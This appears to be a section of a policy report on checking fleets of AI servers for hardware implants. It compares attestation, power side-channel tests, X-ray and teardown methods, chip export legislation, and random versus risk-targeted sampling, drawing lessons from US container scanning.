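Researchers have tried to make seals more sensitive. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a system that sends radio waves through the inside of a computer case and records how they arrive. In its tests, pushing in a needle 0.3 millimetres thick changed the signal measurably. The threshold for tampering is hard to set. If it is too low, false alarms shut down or permanently disable working machines, and if it is too high, the system misses intrusions. Cheap radio equipment also worked, though somewhat less accurately.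 Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, add a surface that reflects radio waves in adjustable ways. A system like this protects a server only from the moment someone switches it on, so it can't detect earlier tampering in the factory.

**Attestation and firmware comparison.** A manufacturer that supports attestation lists a server's parts at the factory, signs the list cryptographically and ties it to a secret key in a security chip on the machine. When the server arrives, the customer's software checks the signature and makes the server prove that it holds the key. The software then lists the parts now installed and compares them with the factory's list. The customer also checks the firmware, the software built into the hardware. The device reports a cryptographic fingerprint of its firmware,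 and the customer compares it with the one the manufacturer says it should have.

Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022) built a prototype of this process, described in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used servers from Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a server built on an Intel board, several laptops and some Seagate hard drives. When they gave Intel's software the parts list of a different machine, and then the wrong certificate, it rejected both. They also changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer, and their monitoring system detected the change.

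These results show that the software can catch a plain mismatch when nobody is trying to hide it. The guide says the evaluation was "neither a comprehensive test of all security components nor a red-team exercise", so nobody played the attacker. The guide gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or time per server. Its equipment list includes no network switches and no servers built for AI.

The software can compare only parts that respond to its queries, so an implant that doesn't respond will be missing from both the factory list and the delivery list. The NIST project left out any protection that a customer can't verify electronically, which excludes most of what an inspector would look for by opening the case. The method also depends on the server being unaltered when the factory lists its parts, because an accurate list of an altered server will still match it on delivery.

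Repairs cause false alarms. After a technician replaces a memory module, the server no longer matches its factory record, and the check fails until someone issues an updated record. In a large fleet with frequent repairs, staff could get used to dismissing mismatches. Still, this is the only test in the table that both checks the inside of the machine and has already been built into servers by manufacturers.

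**Power measurement.** A chip draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the instructions it is running, so a change in its firmware may be visible from outside. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of a small control chip running legitimate firmware. They tested it on 2,000 recordings of the same chip with altered firmware. At a setting meant to flag 1 percent of legitimate recordings, the network flagged 93.2 percent of the altered ones, and at 5 percent it flagged 97.1 percent.

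The altered firmware in that test contained four kinds of tampering at once. The researchers also tested each kind separately. At the stricter setting, the network flagged almost every recording for two kinds, 53 percent for a subtle change to the chip's output, and none for a hidden command that the test task never used. The researchers had expected to miss the hidden command, and they acknowledge that the method covers only the code that the task runs.

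The study is weak evidence about inspecting a fleet. The researchers describe the result as a share of "tampered devices", but every recording came from one chip in one session. They changed its firmware and added no physical parts. The 1 percent setting is based on only four false alarms in 400 legitimate recordings. In the hidden command test, virtually every altered recording scored as more normal than every legitimate one. If the network simply couldn't tell the two apart, their scores should have overlapped. Something besides the tampering must have differed between the batches, and it may have helped the network in the other tests too.

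Even an actual false alarm rate of 1 percent per chip could be too high. If a server contains 50 chips of this kind and the errors are independent, about 40 percent of untouched servers would raise at least one alarm. An operator with 10,000 servers would have to examine roughly 4,000 more closely.

**Comparison with a reference unit.** An inspector can photograph or X-ray a circuit board and compare it with one known to be clean. X-rays show the board's inner layers and the connections underneath chips, which photographs can't show. Thummala and colleagues warn that without a trusted reference, reading such images is subjective and prone to error. A reference helps less when a manufacturer changes suppliers for small parts during a production run, because two clean boards will then look different.

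They estimate in one place that X-ray or destructive analysis takes hours to days per part, and in another that high-assurance methods take days to weeks per device. At one day per board, a single X-ray machine would need 27 years to inspect 10,000 boards. Laboratories therefore use these methods on small samples or on parts already flagged as suspicious. Taking a photograph is much faster, but no one has published a figure for how often photographs would reveal an implant in a real server.

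Other researchers are looking for electrical tests that could do the same job faster. *PDNPulse* (2022) looks for altered boards by measuring the network that delivers power to their parts, and *Parasitic Circus* examines whether a board can be checked without a reference unit. Checking without one would help an operator who suspects the whole production run was altered.

**Teardown.** A laboratory can see inside a chip by stripping away its layers and photographing them with an electron microscope. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that some changes appear only in a layer that costs 16 times as much to photograph well as the metal wiring, so laboratories can apply the method to only a few chips.

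The best-measured test in the table is from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022). One team made small changes to the design files of four chips, and another compared those files with images of the real chips to find the differences. All About Circuits reports that the second team found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5 percent. With so few changes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 80 and 98 percent.

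That rate probably doesn't apply to AI processors. The chips came from manufacturing generations called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and the missed changes were on the smallest chips, according to the university's press release, *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (Innovations Report). Current AI processors are several generations beyond 28 nanometres and have much finer features. The comparison also needs advanced laboratory equipment and qualified experts, according to the abstract posted by the cryptology association IACR (2022). It also needs the design files, which a company that buys servers normally doesn't have.

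### Who inspects, and what they publish

Manufacturers offer some of these checks commercially. Dell can ship servers with a signed record of their parts, and its tool for checking the record works offline. Google says in its published account of its infrastructure security that it vets its component suppliers and puts its own security chips in its machines so that it can authenticate them. Such checks can cover every server, but a company's description of them doesn't show how well they work.

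There are no public figures for how often any of these tests catches tampering in a working fleet, how many harmless servers they flag, or how long staff take to clear one. NIST's guide has a worked example with a 40 percent chance that a compromise goes undetected, but the number illustrates a method of risk assessment and doesn't come from data.

Some researchers have proposed inspecting AI chips under international agreements. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips keep records of the models they train, and that inspectors check the records of randomly chosen chips for forbidden training runs. A small sample is enough because a large training run uses many chips. If a run used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips, checking 300 at random would give a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If just one chip in the country had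 been altered, the same 300 checks would have a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

Shavit's inspectors would be looking for wrongdoing by the chips' owner rather than for an implant. Because the owner might falsify the records, inspectors would also have to confirm that the owner hadn't tampered with the chips. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six possible layers of verification for such agreements, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers. They cautioned that much of the technology had not yet been built or tested under pressure.

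### Checks for smuggling

Most official activity around AI hardware is about smuggling, the diversion of chips to buyers, mainly in China, whom US export rules exclude. The same machine can pass an inspection for smuggling and fail one for tampering, or the reverse. For example, a server with an implant passes a location check if it is in the right building.

The hidden trackers are for catching smugglers. Fortune (2025) says the authorities use them only for shipments already under investigation, to help build criminal cases. They are therefore a form of risk targeting.

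The proposed Chip Security Act would reach much further. Rep. Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the House bill in May 2025, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable ways to track exported chips. Companies could allow periodic on-site audits or inventories, or a US-based company in control of the chips could certify that it had accounted for all of them. Some reports call these certifications "attestations", but they rely on the company's word and involve no cryptographic check of the device.

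The draft also allows location checks by "ping", in which a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The check could show that a chip isn't where its owner claims, but it can't show what else is inside the chip's server.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's version was fairly mild. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it didn't require companies to build location tracking or remote shut-off into chips, accepted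 existing security practices, and let the Commerce Secretary waive some rules. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

As with container scanners, the two sides disagreed about whether the technology was ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it, according to an interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation. Nvidia's later actions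 support his account. The company announced it would require some foreign customers that rent out AI computing to install software that can locate its processors for US government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

A related bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling. It had passed the Senate by May 22, 2026, according to a statement of that date from the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that this act was likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill. According to Eastland, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include it in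 the final version of the defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

The provision closest to fleet inspection would at first require only a study. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarizes a version of the bill that would give the Commerce Secretary a year to assess further security measures, including tamper prevention, and could lead to some of them being required within two years. Because the bill is about smuggling, tamper prevention probably means stopping owners from disabling the location check. That wouldn't necessarily reveal an implant someone else had added to the server.

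## Which lessons carry over to a fleet of AI servers

An operator that checks its own AI servers for implants would avoid some of the problems that stopped container scanning but face others that customs officers never had. The table lists the conditions. Its measurements come from GAO, CBO, and Thummala and colleagues, and the judgements in the last column are inferences.

| Condition | Containers | AI servers | For servers |
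|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the choke point | Foreign governments and port operators | The buyer, at its own loading dock, unless it rents space | Easier |
| Number of sites | 453 foreign ports | One dock per data centre | Easier |
| Variety of contents | Mixed cargo | Long runs of one model, with a reference unit for comparison | Easier, unless someone altered the whole run |
| Physical signal from the threat | Radiation, unless shielding blocks it | None while the implant is idle | Harder |
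| Time per test | 3 to 5 minutes | Minutes to measure one chip's power use; hours to days per part for X-rays | Harder for any thorough test |
| False alarms | An officer can check a radiation alarm in 5 to 10 minutes | No known rate in a working fleet, and no quick second test | Harder |
| Chances to inspect again | None between loading and arrival at a US port | Throughout the server's working life | Easier |
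| Harm from one miss | $58 billion to $1 trillion, all at once | Depends on what the server holds and whether the implant can send it out | Probably less, but slower to notice |

### What the loading dock solves

The biggest difference is authority. CBP lacked power over foreign ports and, as GAO warned, had only limited assurance that the equipment there could detect a weapon. A company that owns its data centre can choose its own inspection equipment, train its own inspectors and refuse to install any server that hasn't passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it highly feasible for inspectors to monitor everything that passes through a data centre's gates. It proposes this for treaties, where two sides have to watch the same gate, so a single owner should find it even easier.

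Companies that rent space have less control. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same data centres, where an attacker could walk in and alter the hardware. An inspection at the dock can't find an implant that someone adds later.

The servers also arrive in one place at a manageable rate. If a data centre receives 12,500 servers over six months, that is about 68 a day, whereas Hong Kong shipped more than 2,400 containers a day to the United States in fiscal year 2008. Holding a server back for a day should be cheap. If it cost $300,000 and lasted five years (round numbers for illustration), each day's delay would waste about $160 of its value. An operator with many small sites could avoid the expense of equipping each one for inspections, because servers are easy to move. Shavit's proposal for inspecting AI chips,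 *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests taking them to a central site for this reason.

Identical servers give inspectors a baseline that customs officers never had, but someone has to maintain it. Thummala and colleagues note that a power profile learned from one type of chip doesn't work for another, and that changing the firmware or clock settings can make a profile outdated. A fleet with six server models and several firmware versions could need dozens of profiles.

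Reference units also don't help if an adversary altered the whole production run. That could happen at a component factory, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that AI data centres depend on some components made in China. Buying the reference units anonymously, or from a different factory, would help against an attacker who intercepts one customer's deliveries, but not against one who controls the only source of a part.

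The operator can also inspect its servers more than once. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies that expect attacks by the most capable states, recommends physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. Thummala and colleagues would repeat their power test whenever technicians update firmware or replace a part. If an operator examined a fresh random 5 percent of its servers every year, a single altered server would have about a 19 percent chance of being selected within four years. But finding an implant doesn't recover anything it has already stolen.

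### What server inspectors lack

CBP used radiation portals as a cheap, passive test for almost every container. An idle implant gives off nothing comparable to radiation, and nobody has found another property that would allow such a test.

The closest substitute is attestation, which relies on the device under suspicion. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit cites a general view among hardware security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. Shavit was considering the chip's owner, and a spy who intercepts a delivery has less time. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that bypass every other security mechanism. To detect tampering, Shavit proposes physical inspection, because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be hard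 to hide from a later examination.

False alarms are likely to be more expensive than at a port, where an officer can check many of them with a handheld detector. A server that fails a power test may next need an X-ray, or a teardown that destroys it. Unlike customs, the operator can return the server or give it work that involves nothing secret. Either option limits the cost of a false alarm, but returning a server that does hold an implant would lose the evidence.

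The adversary may be more capable too. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. An attacker with those resources could buy the same model of server and practice defeating any test on the market.

One missed implant should usually do less harm than one missed bomb. Large AI models don't fit in a single chip's memory, so developers split a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) across many chips, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* explains. An implant in one server might therefore have access to only a fragment of the weights, though a smaller model could fit entirely on one server. A switch handles traffic from many servers, which is a reason to inspect a larger share of the switches than of the servers.

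The operator can also limit the damage in advance. Thiergart and colleagues call for a network with no outside connections, encryption of the data that passes between AI processors, and a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth that would prevent theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail". Ports have no comparable way to limit the damage from a bomb. These defences mostly target theft, but an implant that only has to corrupt a calculation or shut down a machine may not need to send anything out.

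### A cluster of 12,500 servers

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, in 12,500 servers of eight GPUs each. An operator examines 5 percent of the servers, or 625, chosen at random. If *k* servers contain implants and the examination never misses one, the chance of finding at least one is very close to 1 − 0.95^*k*.

The table compares this with a weak test on every server. The weak test's 20 percent detection rate is invented.

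| Plan | 1 altered server | 10 altered servers | 100 altered servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test on a random 5%, with no misses | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Thorough test on a random 5%, missing one implant in five | 4% | 34% | 98% |
| Weak test on every server, finding each implant with 20% probability, independently | 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| Weak test on every server, finding one implant design in five, when all the implants share a design | 20% | 20% | 20% |
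| The same weak test, plus a thorough test on a random 5% with no misses | 24% | 52% | Over 99% |

A weak test on the whole fleet is more likely to find a single altered server than a perfect test on 5 percent of the fleet, as long as the weak test detects more than 5 percent of implants. With a hundred altered servers, the result depends on why the weak test misses implants. If its misses are random, it has a hundred chances to find one, but if it can't detect the implants' design at all, it will miss them all.

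The second case is more realistic. Thummala and colleagues' power test, for example, never caught the hidden command. An attacker who could rehearse would choose a design that the weak test misses, so the test's detection rate would be near zero. The random sample would still work, because the attacker can't know which servers the operator will pick.

The sample has to be much larger if the operator expects only a few implants. With a perfect test, the operator has to sample about 3 percent of the fleet, or 370 servers, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of a hundred altered servers. If ten servers are altered, the sample rises to about 26 percent, or 3,200 servers, and if only one is altered, it rises to 95 percent. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* finds a similar pattern for illicit training runs, where inspectors have to sample a roughly fixed fraction of the chips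 to detect a run of a given size. An operator that doubles its fleet therefore has to inspect twice as many servers if the number of implants stays the same.

Shavit assumes that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, by which he means checking each chip's identity, its records and any signs of physical tampering. At that rate, five inspectors could check the 5,000 GPUs in the random sample in a year, and a hundred could check the whole cluster. X-raying whole servers would take longer. At one day per server, one X-ray machine would need 1.7 years for the sample alone.

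The cheap test adds to this work. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of servers, 125 harmless ones will need thorough examination. If the 1 percent error rate applies to each chip instead, and each server has 50 chips, about 4,900 harmless servers will need it, nearly eight times as many as in the random sample.

### Whether full inspection is impractical

The container mandate looks like strong evidence against inspecting everything, since nobody has ever enforced it.

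The best objection is that the mandate failed for two particular tests in places Congress didn't control. At American seaports, about 98 percent of arriving containers do pass through a radiation portal, which is full inspection for practical purposes.

A defender of the original inference can reply that consent wasn't the only obstacle, because CBP controls the lanes at the land borders and still images only a minority of the cars and trucks there. A detailed X-ray of a server is more like imaging than like a radiation portal scan, since a specialist has to interpret the result.

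Both arguments are sound, but they concern different tests. The record supports the inference for any test that needs an expert's judgement on every unit, but not for an automatic test at a place the operator controls. An operator could run an attestation check like NIST's on all 12,500 servers, though the check might not find an implant.

### Whether risk targeting is enough

CBP relied on targeting after the mandate stalled, and an operator could likewise examine only suspicious deliveries. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce a list from NIST's catalogue of security controls of warning signs, including changes in a part's packaging, specifications, factory location or seller.

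But a capable attacker will avoid those signs. If spies intercept genuine equipment, as the NSA did, and repack it well, it will arrive from the right seller with the right packaging and specifications. Suppose a trusted supplier provides 10,000 of the 12,500 servers and a newer one provides 2,500. If the operator uses all 625 examinations on the newer supplier's servers, an altered server from that supplier has a 25 percent chance of being examined, while one from the trusted supplier has no chance.

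Targeting may have a further weakness even when the risk estimates are perfect. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, studied the secondary screening of travellers and found that selecting people at least in proportion to their risk was no more efficient than choosing them at random. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2010), *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*, this is because officers waste effort screening the same innocent people repeatedly. The best rule is a compromise that Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* calls "square-root-biased sampling". Someone nine times as likely to be a terrorist should be three times as likely to be screened.

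The argument doesn't carry over well to servers. Repeated screening is a problem at airports, where officers may not remember whom they cleared last month, but a data centre can avoid it by recording serial numbers in a spreadsheet. Suppose one of 100 servers is altered. Ten of them came by a risky route, and each of those is nine times as likely to be the altered one as any of the other 90. If inspectors draw servers at random, keep no record and may draw the same one twice, they need 100 draws on average to find the altered server, whether they treat all servers alike or draw each in proportion to its risk. The square-root rule reduces this to 80. If they keep a record and never repeat an examination, they need about 50 on average in random order and about 30 if they start with the ten risky servers.

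So targeting is worth doing when the risk estimates are right, but an operator can't tell whether they are, and an attacker has every reason to make them wrong. CBP had the same difficulty. FreightWaves' *GAO repeats recommendation for better Customs container targeting* reports that GAO wanted better random inspections as a benchmark for the automated system, a practice GAO described as common in computer modelling. In 2006, GAO wrote that CBP planned to compare the results of its random and targeted inspections. This suggests that CBP was running some random inspections by then, but searches found no published comparison.

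Targeting does have an advantage when only one server has been altered. A 5 percent random sample would miss that server 19 times out of 20, whereas a good intelligence tip could lead inspectors straight to it. This is a strong reason to keep some examinations in reserve for tips. But exempting the trusted supplier would leave the operator with no way to discover that the supplier, or someone handling its deliveries, had stopped deserving trust.

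### A cheap test for all and a thorough test for some

The remaining option is to run a cheap test on every server and a thorough one on a share of them, some chosen at random and some on suspicion. Several proposals contain parts of this plan. Thummala and colleagues want a quick screen for every chip and forensic analysis for those it flags. Thiergart and colleagues would have operators assess a sample of AI processors before accepting a delivery, and the control they adopt from NIST allows inspection at random, at set intervals or in response to warning signs. Their acceptance tests check that security features work, for example that the chip rejects unsigned firmware, so a server with an extra part on its circuit board could still pass.

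CBP's system at American ports is close to this model, but it appears to lack a random share for the thorough test.

The best objection is that the cheap test may add very little protection. An attacker who knows what it measures will design around it, and staff who see 12,500 passing results may become less careful. The plan would then depend on the random sample, which has a 5 percent chance of catching a single implant.

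That is largely true for the attacker whom Thiergart and colleagues describe. But the cheap test still has some value, because it rules out easy methods such as altering firmware that the server measures and reports. The attacker then has to use a method that is more expensive and perhaps less reliable, or one that leaves physical traces the thorough test can find. The random sample makes that method risky to use on many servers. No affordable inspection plan has good odds of finding a single well-made implant, so an operator worried about one has to rely on limiting what it could reach and send.

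The operator also has to divide its thorough tests between servers picked at random and servers it has more reason to suspect. In the example with two suppliers, suppose it picks three quarters of its 625 servers at random from the whole fleet and the rest from the newer supplier. An altered server from the newer supplier then has about a 10 percent chance of selection, up from 5 percent under purely random sampling, while one from the trusted supplier has a 3.75 percent chance, down from 5. This roughly doubles the operator's chances against attackers who can't get into the trusted supply chain, in exchange for a little less protection against the cleverest attackers, who can.

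This split also preserves suppliers' incentive to maintain good security. GAO noted that if CBP scanned every container, companies in its trusted-trader program would no longer get less scrutiny, one of their main rewards for good security. An operator that uses both methods can examine a careful supplier's servers less often without exempting them.

Random selection works only if nobody can predict what will be selected. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspectors name the chips they want by their unique identifiers, and that inspections often take place at short notice and at random times. An operator could pick the serial numbers at random after the servers have arrived, and withhold the list from anyone who handled the delivery.

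### Drafting a rule

The container record suggests several precautions for anyone who writes a rule on fleet inspection. These are inferences, except where a source is named.

Section 982 of the U.S. Code specifies the types of machine but not what they must be able to find, so a blurred image still counted as a scan in the pilot. A rule for servers could require inspectors to find a stated share of implants planted by a test team. This is easier with servers than with containers, since the team can alter some spare machines and mix them into a delivery. If inspectors found 27 of 30 implants, the true detection rate would probably lie between 74 and 98 percent. The rule should also set the share of servers that get the thorough test. The control in Thiergart and colleagues' draft instead lets each organization choose which components to inspect and how often.

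Congress required scanning at foreign ports, where it had no authority, and left open who would pay. For AI servers, the natural place to inspect is the data centre's loading dock, before first use, with another check after repairs, and the owner could pay. In a rented building, the rule would have to specify whether the landlord or the tenant inspects, and who may touch the machines afterwards. If suppliers did the inspecting, they would have the same conflict of interest that CBP saw in terminal operators, because suppliers earn money by shipping quickly.

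**False alarms.** The container law doesn't define a "sufficiently low false alarm rate". A rule for servers should set a numerical limit, per server rather than per chip. Thummala and colleagues suggest setting the threshold according to how many flagged devices the laboratory can examine. That is practical, but an operator with a small laboratory could use it to justify a test that flags almost nothing, so the rule should also set a minimum detection rate.

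CBP piloted full scanning only at three small ports, so it found out little about the ports that mattered most. Congress seems to have learned from this. The 2018 law on scanners for domestic ports lets DHS run a pilot at up to four ports, which must have distinctive features and different volumes of trade, according to the U.S. Code. A pilot for servers should begin at a large data centre and cover every server in at least one hall, because queues, repairs and mixed firmware versions will cause the most trouble there.

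Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security can keep extending the container deadline without anyone first measuring false alarms or delays. The 2018 law is better in this respect because it requires DHS to assess proposed scanners on false alarms, processing delays and effects on the supply chain. It doesn't list missed threats, although DHS may add other measures. A rule for AI servers could allow a delay only when published measurements from the pilot show that the test fails to meet a stated limit. The rule could also make the delay expire unless someone repeats the measurements.

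Publishing everything would help an attacker learn which implants the test misses. The operator could publish its coverage, its false alarm rate and the time it spends on each server, and show the detection rate only to an independent auditor.
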